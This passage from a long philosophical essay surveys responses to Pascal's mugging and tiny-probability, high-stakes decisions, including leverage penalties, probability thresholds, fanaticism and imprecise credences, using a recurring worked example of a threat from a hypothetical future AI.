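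*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* derives a similar penalty differently. It argues that someone who knows nothing about the size of a world outside ours should give a world of size *n* a probability proportional to 1/*n*. Worlds of that size could also have simulated universes of many other sizes, which adds another factor of 1/*n*. The sum over all sizes still diverges, even though a probability that falls as 1/*n*² makes each larger threat less worrying than the last, because multiplying 1/*n*² by *n* victims leaves 1/*n*, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. The paper also argues that a larger world is more complex because a program needs more memory to run it, but a complexity prior counts only the program's length.

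### Whether any evidence would be enough

Yudkowsky was uneasy about the penalty because it seems to prevent a person from ever believing she can do a vast amount of good. He calls such a person Pascal's Muggle. In his story, the mugger offers to save 10^(10^100) lives, and the muggle says no. The mugger then tears open the sky and shows her an image of himself at the controls. She agrees this is impressive, but her starting probability was one in 10^(10^100), and no evidence she could see in a human lifetime would be strong enough to overcome that. Later she rejects a colleague's simple equations explaining dark energy, even though they fit all the data, because if they were true, people living today could affect the lives of 10^(10^100) descendants.

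When the numbers are smaller, evidence can overcome the penalty. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises the concern that the penalty would make us absurdly pessimistic about climate change, since what we do now may affect billions or trillions of future people. But Yudkowsky argues that ordinary experience can overcome even the penalty on the claim that humanity will decide the fate of all the galaxies we can reach. He estimates that claim's prior probability at around 10^−68. Overcoming a prior that low takes about 226 bits of evidence, and looking around a room on Earth provides far more, as long as few beings elsewhere have the same experiences.

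*Pascal's Mugging, Finite or Unbounded Resources?* argues that the objection misuses probability theory. Bayes' rule divides by P(evidence), the overall chance of seeing the evidence, so an extremely unlikely claim can become credible if the evidence was just as unlikely. If a machine picked a whole number at random between 0 and 3^^^^3 and showed you a 7, you would readily believe you had seen a 7, even though the chance of that was about one in 3^^^^3. Similarly, if only a real Matrix Lord could tear open the sky, then seeing it happen was as improbable as meeting one, and you should be convinced.

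A reader pointed out that no human experience can be as improbable as one in 3^^^^3, because your brain is vastly more likely than that to produce the image of a torn sky, or of a 7, by accident. Suppose a claim about 10^100 people has a prior probability of 10^−100, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that a hallucination or a trick would make you see the sky open. P(evidence) is then at least 10^−9, so seeing it can't raise your credence in the claim above about 10^−91, and you should still think you are hallucinating.

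The author replied that believing your senses are full of noise gives you no particular reason to do anything, so the small chance that they aren't can still decide what you do. A credence of 10^−91 multiplied by 10^100 people is a billion expected lives, which is well worth five dollars. Yudkowsky had noticed the same thing. A person who uses the penalty refuses a mugger who offers only a story but pays after the sky opens, because her willingness to pay depends on how strong the evidence is and not on how large a number the mugger names.

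Yudkowsky still found it odd that she would hand over the money while practically certain it would do no good. He thought that someone who saw the sky open should update her original probability and also doubt the reasoning behind it. For this and other reasons, he considered the problem unsolved.

Another of the post's readers objected that nobody can be certain that the penalty is correct. If you give even a 1% chance to a prior without it, your expected value includes 1% of a divergent sum, which still diverges. The author answered that on this reasoning any gibberish with 3^^^^3 in it would count as a mugging. That reply shows that the conclusion is unwelcome but doesn't identify an error in the reasoning. The penalty works only if you build it into every hypothesis you consider. A limit on utility is less exposed to this objection because it restricts what you value and holds whatever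 you believe about the world, though you might also doubt that your values should be limited.

The leverage penalty also barely applies to threats to a single person. Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself, and the basilisk would punish the person who refused, so no one in either story controls what happens to an unusual number of other people. You could extend the penalty by counting days of life instead of people, and ask how likely it is that today is the one day that decides what happens on 10^18 others. But ordinary decisions about health or marriage already affect thousands of later days, so the penalty would have to allow for that much influence. At most, it would limit how fast the threatened harm can grow compared with how fast its probability falls. It wouldn't show that a threat of 10^15 units, at one chance in a trillion, is too small to matter.

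## Decide whether very small probabilities should count

The quickest way to refuse a one-in-a-trillion threat is to treat one in a trillion as zero. The threatened harm then drops out of the calculation. Complying still loses you 100 units, so you refuse, without needing a counter-threat, a count of bits or a limit on utility.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace the idea of ignoring very small probabilities to a 1714 letter in which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that people should treat them as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, a recent defender of the view, calls it Nicolausian discounting.

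### Where to put the threshold

In 1777, the French naturalist Buffon concluded that anyone may treat a chance of one in ten thousand or less as zero. By the mortality tables of his day, that was about a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the next 24 hours, and healthy men of that age didn't worry about it.

The threat in the worked example is a hundred million times less likely than Buffon's threshold, so he would ignore it. With a threshold of 10^−30, you would have to count it in full, and if there were no counter-threats, complying would again be 900 units better. Beckstead and Thomas note that no natural boundary separates high from low probabilities. It is hard to see how anyone could choose between the two thresholds except by the answers they give.

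Ignored risks also add up. A man who runs a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death every day for 10,000 days, or about 27 years, has a 63% chance of dying from it. He may be right not to worry about it each morning, but he would be foolish to refuse an easy precaution that removed the risk.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith has defended thresholds without relying on a particular figure. Wilkinson (2022) describes his argument in *In Defense of Fanaticism* in order to reject it. According to the argument, everyone agrees that you may ignore an outcome whose probability is exactly zero. But people have limited time and can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so a sensible rule must allow a margin of error. Smith concludes that you may ignore any outcome whose probability is below some small number ε.

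Wilkinson replies that the new rule needs a margin of error too. If you may ignore anything below ε, then by the same reasoning you may ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. He adds that Smith seems to prefer a version in which ε can vary. When a choice has finitely many possible outcomes, Smith can set ε below the probability of the least likely one. In the worked example that means counting the threat, so this version helps only when there are infinitely many possible outcomes, as in the St. Petersburg game.

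Monton's own argument is that you only live once. Maximising expected value works well over a long series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough for one-in-a-trillion chances to average out. If you faced a new threat with those odds every second for 80 years, the chance that even one was real would be about one in 400.

Wilkinson grants that Monton's argument seems good when only your own life is at stake. But how well the world goes depends on very many decisions by different people, and if they all maximised expected value, even very unlikely gambles would sometimes succeed. So the argument is stronger for someone worried about her own punishment than for someone asked to protect strangers.

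### Dividing outcomes too finely

A threshold also needs a rule for what counts as one outcome. The mugger in Hiller and Hasan's dialogue exploits the lack of such a rule by dividing a blow to the head among quadrillionths of a second and asking why Pascal should worry about any of them.

Beckstead and Thomas consider the problem fatal to the simple form of the view. Suppose someone will give you a random length of happy life, up to a year. Every exact length has a probability of zero, so if you ignore improbable outcomes, you have to ignore them all. Or suppose someone offers you a one-half chance of ten happy years. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold. Whether the view rates the offer as excellent or worthless then depends on whether you count those ways as one outcome or many.

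They suggest a repair called tail discounting. An outcome is in the bad tail if the chance of doing that badly or worse, rather than the chance of that exact outcome, is below the threshold. It is in the good tail if the chance of doing that well or better is below the threshold. You compare your options without the tails and use the tails only to break ties.

This approach handles the blow to the head. However finely the mugger divides the time, the chance of an injury at least that bad stays the same, so Pascal still has a reason to step back. In the worked example, the approach favors refusing if the threshold is one in ten thousand. The chance of losing 10^15 units by refusing is only 10^−12, so that loss falls in the bad tail and is ignored. Refusing is then worth 0 and complying −100.

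But suppose you already face an unavoidable risk, slightly above one in ten thousand, of something just as terrible. That risk fills the bad tail by itself, so the threat's extra one in a trillion falls outside the tail and counts in full. Under tail discounting, you should therefore comply. It is odd that an unrelated danger should make you give in to the basilisk. Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse tail discounting. They call it more defensible than the simple form, but think it leads to an especially implausible kind of caution.

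### A chain of small trades

The opposite view is fanaticism. Wilkinson defines it as the view that for any modest good that is certain, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some finite good so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain good. Expected value theory implies this if value has no limit, but Wilkinson argues that fanaticism is hard to avoid even for people who reject expected value.

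His first argument, which he credits to Beckstead, begins with three offers:

- one life saved for certain
- 10^10 lives saved with probability 0.999999
- 10^(10^10) lives saved with probability 0.999999²

The second offer seems better than the first, since it saves ten billion people and almost never fails. The third seems better than the second for the same reason. You can keep lowering the chance of success by one part in a million at each step and raising the number of lives as much as you like. After about 28 million steps, the chance of success is below one in a trillion. If every offer is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first, and you should give up a certain rescue for a less than one-in-a-trillion chance of a larger one.

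Beckstead and Thomas tell a version in which you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

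Every theory, they show, has to accept one of three unwelcome results:

- A reckless theory recommends all the trades, and so gives up something certain for almost no chance of anything.
- A timid theory permits you to turn down some trade, however much larger the prize and however slight the drop in its probability.
- A non-transitive theory holds that each ticket is better than the one before it but that the last isn't better than the first.

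Someone with Buffon's threshold is timid. He would accept 9,205 of the devil's trades and refuse the next, because it would lower his chance of success from just above one in ten thousand to just below. He would refuse even if the devil offered to multiply the prize by a trillion instead of ten. A limit on utility also leads to timidity, but more gradually, as larger prizes add less and less utility.

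Wilkinson accepts that some readers will consider timidity a minor drawback. He warns them not to rely on their intuitions about small probabilities, and cites experiments in which people misjudged such probabilities. Jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million. In another study, people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are good examples of people ignoring chances they should have counted, but they don't show that ignoring one chance in a trillion is the same kind of mistake.

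Beckstead and Thomas argue more directly against timidity. Suppose a raffle gives you a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. Someone offers to change the prize so that it saves 10,000 people in 99% of winning cases and 999 in the rest. You would surely agree, since at worst one fewer person survives. A second change raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller one to 998. After a thousand changes, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise save nobody. If every change was an improvement, a large enough prize has made up for the drop from 10% to 9.9%. A timid person who refuses that exchange has to say which change made things worse.

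The same choice arises for harms. A reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of suffering for sufficiently longer. A timid person must at some point stop caring how much longer the suffering might last. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than a limit on how good life can be, because further years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad.

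### Ignoring a million small risks

Another argument starts from the refusal to be fanatical. *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, by Christian Tarsney, concerns people who think that a large enough certain improvement outweighs any change in what happens with a small enough probability. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, they think this however bad or good the improbable outcomes are. Tarsney argues that the view conflicts with three assumptions:

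- For every outcome, a better one and a worse one are possible.
- If one outcome is better than another, having it for certain is better than having the other for certain.
- If each prospect in a chain is better than the one before it, the first isn't better than the last.

A wheel with a million numbers shows how the conflict arises. Suppose you think a guaranteed extra happy day outweighs any loss that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening. I offer you a happy day whatever number comes up, on condition that you lose two million happy days if it is number 1. You accept. I then offer you another day on the same terms for number 2, and so on through all the numbers. By the end, you have gained a million days and are certain to lose two million.

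You could stop early by looking at the deals together. After two of them, your chance of losing two million days is two in a million, which you may consider too high. But then you no longer think a certain day outweighs every one-in-a-million loss. Whether it does depends on the other risks you are running, as it did with tail discounting.

Tarsney concludes that nobody can hold the anti-fanatical view in full generality. He is more cautious about the opposite conclusion, because even a weak form of fanaticism requires much more contentious assumptions. The argument also has limited force against someone who ignores the basilisk. If she ignores probabilities below one in a trillion, she would have to accept something like a trillion bad deals before the losses became certain, and nobody is offering her that many.

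### Lives in a distant galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a timid person's choices depend on things she can't affect. Suppose one act would create *N* happy lives with probability *p*, and another would create far fewer, *n*, with a far smaller probability, *q*. The first act is obviously better.

Now suppose that *n* happy lives may also exist in a distant galaxy, and that they exist in exactly the cases in which the first act would succeed. Counting everyone, the total number of lives is:

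| | Probability *p* | Probability *q* | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First act | *n* + *N* | 0 | 0 |
| Second act | *n* | *n* | 0 |

The first act should still be better, because neither act affects the distant galaxy. But choosing it now means giving up a slightly higher chance of *n* lives for a slightly lower chance of many more, a trade that a timid person sometimes refuses. Refusing it here would make her choice depend on the distant galaxy, while always accepting such trades can lead her, one trade at a time, to fanaticism.

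Russell (2023) replies in *On two arguments for fanaticism* that the principle behind this argument can't be true in general. The principle, which he calls Separability, is that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. He tests it with three lotteries.

Lottery W is the St. Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes instead of dollars. Lotteries X and Y also use a bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many lives as W, minus one. If it lands tails, the outcomes of X and Y are swapped.

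X therefore has a ½ chance of 1 life, a ¼ chance of 3, a ⅛ chance of 7, and so on. W has the same chances of 2, 4 and 8, so W is better than X, and for the same reason it is better than Y. By Separability, running W here and an identical lottery in a distant galaxy must be better than running X here and Y there. But whichever way the bonus coin lands, X and Y together create exactly twice as many lives as W:

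1 + (2W − 1) = 2W.

So two copies of W would have to be better than something that always gives the same total as two copies of W.

The contradiction depends on prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes, which the galaxy argument for fanaticism doesn't need. Restricting Separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes therefore removes the contradiction, and the argument still works. Russell asks why anyone would believe the restricted principle but not the general one. He also shows that the general principle, with some further assumptions, implies that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson defends a related argument against this objection in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*. Russell says that he doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and that every consistent view he has found is very strange.

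### Uncertainty about everything else

Stochastic dominance compares two acts' chances of reaching each level of value. It usually can't rank complying and refusing if you consider only the outcomes of those acts, because complying makes a small loss certain while refusing makes a huge loss possible. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney pointed out that this can change once you include your uncertainty about how much value the rest of the world contains.

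Suppose that this background value could be far above or below some central figure, that its average distance from that figure is 10^15 units, and that larger distances become less likely at a steady exponential rate. Pick any level of total value, and ask how each act might take you below it:

- Complying does so only if the background value is less than 100 units above that level.
- Refusing does so only if the background value is less than 10^15 units above that level and the threat is real.

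The background is so spread out that it has very little chance of being within any particular 100 units. At every level, refusing is at least six times as likely as complying to take you below it. Complying therefore dominates, and you can conclude this without accepting expected value. If the average distance were only 10^12 units, neither act would dominate. Complying starts to dominate at about 10^14 units.

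This calculation leaves out counter-threats and requires an enormous spread. If a unit is an hour of contentment, 10^14 units is more than 11 billion years of contentment. Someone adding up all the happiness and suffering in the universe might well be that uncertain about the total. A person who cares only about her own life normally isn't, so the argument gives her much less reason to obey the basilisk.

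Wilkinson builds on Tarsney's result with an example about the ancient Indus Valley. If you reject fanaticism, there will be a risky option that you don't prefer to a safe one when you consider them alone. But if you are uncertain enough about how well people lived in the Indus Valley, adding that uncertainty can make the risky option dominate, so you should choose it. Yet you know that whatever archaeologists discovered about the valley, you would go back to not preferring it. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. Russell replies, as he did about the galaxies, that the principle that makes this seem absurd, in its general form, counts against fanaticism too.

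### Planning for your own mistakes

One could blame the probability estimate rather than the decision rule. Nobody is good at telling 10^−16 from 10^−19, and in Bostrom's story that difference determines whether the mugger's offer is a good deal. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the dialogue with a friend, Arnauld, who asks Pascal to decide in advance how he will treat the next mugger, allowing for mistakes he may make when he meets the mugger.

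In a simple model, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest, and the other half have a 10^−20 chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, so his estimate is a blind guess, and the best figure for any mugger is the average, about 5 × 10^−17. The mugger asks for Pascal's estimate, then offers enough happy days that, by Pascal's estimate, the offer is worth 1.5 expected days, while the wallet is worth only one.

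| Pascal's estimate | Days offered | Expected days, by Pascal's estimate | Expected days, using the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | 1.5 | about 0.75 |
| 10^−20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 1.5 | about 7,500 |

Pascal should therefore plan to turn down the mugger who seems more honest and pay the one who seems less honest. This is bizarre, but it follows from how the mugger sets his offer. A low estimate of his honesty is probably too low, and he has raised his offer to match it. The plan also gives Pascal little protection, because the original offer, which seemed to be worth 100 days, is still worth 50.

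Pascal objects that if he knows his guesses are worthless, he should ignore them and keep to the average. Arnauld agrees, but says that a real person's impressions are worth something, and that the person can misjudge how much.

Errors may also tend to make long shots look better than they are. Suppose the true probability is 10^−15 and your estimate is equally likely to be ten times too low, correct or ten times too high. Your average estimate will be 3.7 × 10^−15, nearly four times the true value. Russell suggests that people choosing between a proven charity and a speculative one should expect this bias and scale down their estimates. But his characters agree that a surprisingly low estimate may need scaling up, and that some offers will still be large enough to accept.

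The threat in the worked example is easier to handle than the mugger's offer because the harm stays at 10^15 units whatever probability a person estimates. If she puts *pT* at 10^−12 but expects such estimates to be more than ten times too high on average, she should plan to refuse. An error of that size is plausible if she has lost sleep over the idea for a week. However, she has to base the correction on what she knows about her own judgment, and a harm of 10^18 units would require a correction a thousand times larger.

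### A vote, a car journey and a pint of beer

People act on small probabilities all the time. In *Summary*, a short account of Beckstead and Thomas's paper, Francis mentions the risk that a car will kill you on the way to the shops. It would be silly to stay at home to avoid that risk, but you still look before crossing the road.

Voting involves longer odds. In a close election with ten million voters, one vote might have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result. If the better candidate would leave each of ten million people 100 units better off, the expected benefit of voting is

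10^−7 × 10^9 = 100 units.

By Buffon's threshold, you should treat that chance as zero, and so should every other voter, even though the voters together decide who wins. A lower threshold might count the vote and still exclude the basilisk, but a better way to tell them apart is to ask what makes one act more likely than the other to lead to the outcome, then reverse the story and see whether it still makes sense.

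A vote for one candidate is more likely to elect her than her opponent because of how officials count ballots. In Hiller and Hasan's example of a car journey, driving is more likely to harm the climate than help it because greenhouse gases trap heat. Driving could help the climate only through an unusual coincidence. Pascal, the driver in their example, counts the small risk of harm but still drives to work because he judges that the benefits outweigh the expected harm.

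In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Dylan Balfour describes a harder case. A mugger in a pub tells a modern descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The mugger says that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on, so the vaccine will be ready in time if Pascal buys the mugger a pint.

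Pascal gives the plague a credence of one in a billion, and the rest of the story one in a million if the plague is real. Together they make one in a quadrillion. But if humanity survives for as long as the Earth is habitable, about ten quadrillion more people could live, so the expected benefit is

10^−15 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

Pascal replies that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out early from some other cause. This reduces the benefit to a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days per life, that is still 2,000 days for the price of a pint (the mugger says 200, which seems to be a slip), so Pascal buys the drink.

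Unlike the magician in the alley, this mugger offers a mechanism that breaks no law of nature. But his story is easy to reverse. Suppose the secret organisation owns the brewery and needs £2 to finish making the disease. Buying the pint would then kill everyone, and Pascal knows nothing about the brewery that makes this version less likely than the mugger's. The only support for the mugger's version is his own word, and he wants a drink. Even if Pascal thought the mugger's version slightly more likely, he could give the £2 to a laboratory he knows is working on vaccines.

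The mugger then warns Pascal that every choice he makes could affect humanity's survival. If he drives to one shop, he will pass an important diplomatic building and might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that this shop uses calming blue packaging, while the other uses bright orange, so helping the blue shop stay in business might keep some future leader from making a rash decision.

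Pascal proposes to treat the two risks as equal and choose the shop he likes. The mugger objects that having a story on each side doesn't make the stories equally likely, and that even the smallest difference is enough to decide. The mugger is right on both points. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, a difference of one in ten quadrillion in the chance of extinction equals one expected life. But neither of them can measure a difference that small, so the mugger can't tell Pascal which shop to avoid. The voter, by contrast, knows which way her vote pushes the result, even if she is unsure how much it matters.

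The basilisk's story is harder to reverse than the brewery's, because the AI's demand fits its purpose. But the threat depends on people being able to detect a bluff, and nobody can yet examine the AI the way a voter can find out how officials count the ballots.

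## Choose when the balance could go either way

Suppose you have compared the two sides in all these ways and still can't rank them, as in the cases Greaves calls complex cluelessness. You can say only that the counter-threat is between half and twice as likely as the threat.

Let *r* be *pC* divided by *pT*, with *pT* still at 10^−12. Refusing has an expected value of −1,000 units whatever *r* is, and complying has an expected value of −100 − 1,000 × *r* units.

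Complying could therefore be anywhere from 400 units better than refusing, if *r* is 0.5, to 1,100 units worse, if *r* is 2. The two are equally good if *r* is 0.9. Refusing is better over most of the range, but that doesn't make it probably better, because the size of each part depends on what you measure, as with the friend's 60-mile drive. Complying is better from 0.5 to 0.9, which is 27% of the range if you measure *r* itself and 42% if you count doublings of *r*.

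### A range instead of a number

An imprecise credence represents a belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues against the idea but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next thing will be toothpaste?

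If a biased coin has landed heads in 83% of several thousand tosses, you should be about 83% confident of heads next time. You should also be about 50% confident that the number of people born in 1984 was even, since you have no reason to favour odd or even. The bag gives you neither a track record nor a symmetry. Answers of 18%, 54% and 91% all seem arbitrary, and a faster computer wouldn't help you choose between them. Many philosophers conclude that your credence should cover a range, perhaps from 10% to 80%. A threat with conflicting reasons on each side is more like the bag than the coin or the birth count.

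Someone who can't justify an exact value for *r* may find an exact lower limit just as hard to justify, yet the choice can depend on that limit. If *r* lies between 0.5 and 2, you can't rank the two acts, but if it lies between 0.91 and 2, refusing is always better. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) mentions the possibility of a set with blurred edges, to which a probability can belong to a greater or lesser degree.

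### Rules for choosing with a range

Duncan found the Wager indeterminate, so his readers need another rule for choosing. Under the maximality rule, you may choose an act unless some other act has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. Complying is better if *r* is 0.5 and refusing is better if *r* is 2, so you may do either.

Maximality does settle the choice if complying requires a large enough sacrifice. At best, complying prevents 500 more units of expected harm than it causes, so you should refuse any demand that would require you to sacrifice more than 500 units. If the threatened harm were 10^18 units, that limit would rise to 500,000.

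A stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits an act only if it has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the set. With two acts, it agrees with maximality. Suppose you could also pay someone 10 units to toss a coin, and you would then comply or refuse depending on how it landed. Paying for the toss is better than refusing if *r* is below 0.88, and better than complying if *r* is above 0.92, so maximality permits it. But for every value of *r*, at least one of the two original acts is better than paying for the toss, so E-admissibility forbids it. Mogensen lists this kind of case first among maximality's faults, but thinks the alternatives have faults too.

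Greaves also considers a much stricter criterion, which permits an act only if no other act does better under any probability in the set. Neither complying nor refusing passes this test, though you have to do one of them. Another proposal she considers treats each probability as one way of making a vague belief exact. If an act is permissible under some of these probabilities but not others, there may be no definite answer to whether it is permissible.

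Gamma-maximin does rank the two acts, by the lowest expected value each could have. With *pT* fixed, refusing ranks higher, since −1,000 is better than −2,100. But you could get the same range of ratios by fixing *pC* at 10^−12 and letting *pT* vary.

| What you are unsure about | Worst case for refusing | Worst case for complying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *pC* is between 0.5 × 10^−12 and 2 × 10^−12 | −1,000 | −2,100 | Refuse |
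| *pT* is between 0.5 × 10^−12 and 2 × 10^−12 | −2,000 | −1,100 | Comply |
| Both could be anywhere in that range | −2,000 | −2,100 | Refuse |

In the first two rows, *r* ranges from 0.5 to 2, but the choices are opposite. Under gamma-maximin, you avoid whichever danger you know less precisely. A mugger could exploit this by keeping his story vague, as long as the vagueness raised the highest probability you would consider. When you are equally unsure about both agents, the worst cases differ only by the 100 units you lose by complying, so you refuse.

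### Two bets on the rain

The orthodox reply is to make your best single estimate, however you can, and act on it. If your estimate of *r* is 0.8, complying is better by 100 units, and if it is 1, refusing is better by 100. Greaves allows that this may be the right answer. Mogensen calls a reply of this kind naive because it assumes your evidence supports a precise probability when often it doesn't.

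Elga defends single estimates with two bets, which could be on whether it will rain tomorrow:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

You know that someone will offer you A and then immediately B, and that you won't change your mind about the weather in between. Taking both bets guarantees you $5, so it would be foolish to reject both. A person with a single credence in rain never has a reason to reject both, because A is worth taking if her credence is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%.

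Suppose your credence in rain spans 10% to 80%. The expected value of A then ranges from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and that of B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If you apply maximality to each bet as it comes, you may turn down both and so give up a certain $5. Gamma-maximin, applied to each bet separately, requires you to turn down both, because each bet's lowest expected value is negative.

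A worried person could lose out in a similar way. Suppose she gives up 100 units to comply, and the next day she can undo her compliance but can't get them back. Assume both agents care only about what she finally does. Refusing then has an expected value of −1,100, which could be better or worse than the expected value of complying, so maximality permits her to change her mind. Each decision was permissible, but she ends up 100 units worse off than if she had refused from the start.

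One solution is to apply the rule to whole plans. Whatever the probability, taking both bets is better than turning both down, so you may not plan to turn both down. Likewise, the worried person may plan to comply or to refuse, but not to pay and then refuse. The drawback is that she has to let a past payment affect her later choice, even though the money is gone whatever she does.

In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong, and that a person with imprecise credences can make a reasonable series of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also thinks that Elga doesn't prove his case. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already accepted that turning down both bets could be rational. Elga finds this implausible but has no further argument against it, and only asks his readers to picture someone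 turning down both.

Even if Elga is right that a perfectly rational person has precise credences, his conclusion gives less guidance than it seems to, because he leaves open whether two such people could have different credences on the same evidence. If they could, one might put *r* at 0.8 and comply while the other put it at 1.2 and refused, and neither could show the other which answer was right.

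You might take the middle of the range as your estimate. Elga objects that if your credence in a claim runs from 10% to 80%, you would have to value a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at exactly $45, which is as falsely precise as a credence of exactly 45%. The verdict also depends on which probability is uncertain, as it does with gamma-maximin. The middle value is 1.25 × 10^−12 in either case, but refusing is better by 350 units if *pC* is uncertain, and complying is better by 150 if *pT* is. Counting in doublings puts the middle of the range at *r* = 1 either way, which favours refusing by 100, but the evidence doesn't require you to count in doublings.

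### Whether more thought would help

Greaves describes a "decision discomfort" that people feel in cases of complex cluelessness. On the orthodox view, this discomfort seems to have no rational basis. Some defenders of single estimates justify it by how fragile an estimate is, meaning how easily further thought would change it.

A credence of 0.5 in heads is resilient if you have tossed the coin thousands of times, but a credence of 0.5 that economic growth in poor countries will be good for the distant future is fragile, because an hour's reading might move it to 0.4 or 0.6. On this view, people are uncomfortable when a lot depends on a fragile credence and they are about to act without investigating. They don't feel this discomfort about which way to wave a hand to prevent a distant hurricane, because no amount of study would tell them.

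Political forecasting gives some support to single estimates. In December 2017, a forecasting site asked how likely it was that another EU country would schedule, before 2019, a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone. One participant, who defends single estimates, answered 10% after almost no research, and no country scheduled one. People who make many quick guesses tend to do better than chance, and they improve as they learn more. Someone whose credence spanned 1% to 60% couldn't have said whether to accept an even bet against a referendum.

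But forecasters find out whether they were right, and nobody has ever scored a guess about which acts an unknown future agent will punish.

If you do have a single estimate, you can calculate how much an investigation is worth. Suppose you think *r* is equally likely to be 0.5, 1 or 2. On average, complying is then about 267 units worse than refusing, so you would refuse. If you could learn the true value, you would switch to complying only if it was 0.5, which would gain you 400 units. There is a one-third chance of that, so the information is worth about 133 units. If an investigation had only a 1% chance of revealing *r*, it would be worth about 1.3 units. If a unit is an hour of ordinary contentment, you could justify giving up about 80 minutes of it to investigate.

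The same calculation gives absurd results when the stakes are larger. If the threatened harm were 10^18 units, a 1% chance of learning *r* would justify about 1,670 hours of inquiry, and a larger harm would justify more. Inquiry into an acausal threat might also do harm, because an agent has more reason to follow through if you can tell whether it is bluffing.

### How far the problem spreads

Mogensen shows that maximality can permit far more than most people expect. He compares Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500, with the Against Malaria Foundation. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation can save the life of a child under five for about $4,500. The foundation therefore seems clearly the better choice for anyone who wants to do the most good.

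Like Greaves, however, Mogensen thinks that the remote effects of such gifts could easily matter more than the immediate benefits. If your credences about these effects are spread widely enough, some of them will favour Make-A-Wish. Someone who cares only about doing good may then give to either charity. Mogensen concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that gives serious weight to the long-term future, accounts for how little we know about it and still supports the usual ranking of charities.

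His argument that credences should be spread this widely relies largely on intuition. Critics also object that maximality lets a single probability in the set block a preference between two options. If the malaria charity is better on almost all of the probabilities but not on one, the rule treats the two gifts as if you had no view at all. Most people think some of the probabilities in their range are more plausible than others, even if they can't say by how much.

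New evidence may also fail to help, depending on the range you start with. Suppose you learn something that is three times as likely if the threat is real as if the counter-threat is real. Every value of *r* falls to a third of what it was, so a range from 0.5 to 2 becomes a range from about 0.17 to 0.67. With *pT* still at 10^−12, complying is now better across the whole range. But if your range had included every positive number, it would still do so however much evidence you gathered.

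Another objection is that the same reasoning applies to a person's own interests. If we are clueless about the long run, it is unclear why anyone should look before crossing a road. One reply is that people are much less clueless about their own futures than about the world's, because a human life is short and people can usually notice when their lives are going badly and respond. That reply applies to most people, but someone who fears the basilisk thinks a distant agent may do her more harm than everything else in her life combined. If she also imagines agents who would punish her for looking before she crosses, and can't weigh them against the others, maximality permits her to cross without looking.

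### Setting aside what you can't judge

Most people would look before crossing a road and ignore what distant agents might think of it. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, try to justify this habit. They group an act's consequences by the people affected, whom they call beneficiaries, and set aside the beneficiaries for whom you can't tell which act is better.

They illustrate this with a simplified version of the two charities. A gift to the malaria charity is worth 10 to one child, and a gift to Make-A-Wish is worth 1 to another. Future generations receive −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if you give to Make-A-Wish, and anywhere from 30% to 80% if you give to the malaria charity. Counting everyone, the expected value is 6 for the Make-A-Wish gift and between −60 and 15 for the malaria gift, so you can't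 rank them. If you set future generations aside, the malaria gift is better, because it is worth 10 rather than 1.

Under this approach, you ignore an effect only because you can't tell which act it favours, however likely the effect is. This differs from ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold.

How the theory treats the sure cost *k* depends on who would suffer. Suppose the threat and the counter-threat are directed at the same strangers. You can't tell whether complying would be good or bad for them, but you know it would cost you 100 units. You therefore set aside the effects on the strangers and refuse because of the known cost.

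If the two agents would harm different people, the theory gives no answer. Complying spares the threat's victims 1,000 units of expected harm and exposes the counter-threat's victims to between 500 and 2,000. You know which act is better for each group, and are clueless only about the total. In the version of bracketing that the paper favours, you find the largest sets of people for whom the comparison is clear, and rank one act above the other only if no such set does better under the other. Here one set consists of you and the threat's victims, who do better by 900 units if you comply. Another consists of you and the counter-threat's victims, who do better if you refuse.

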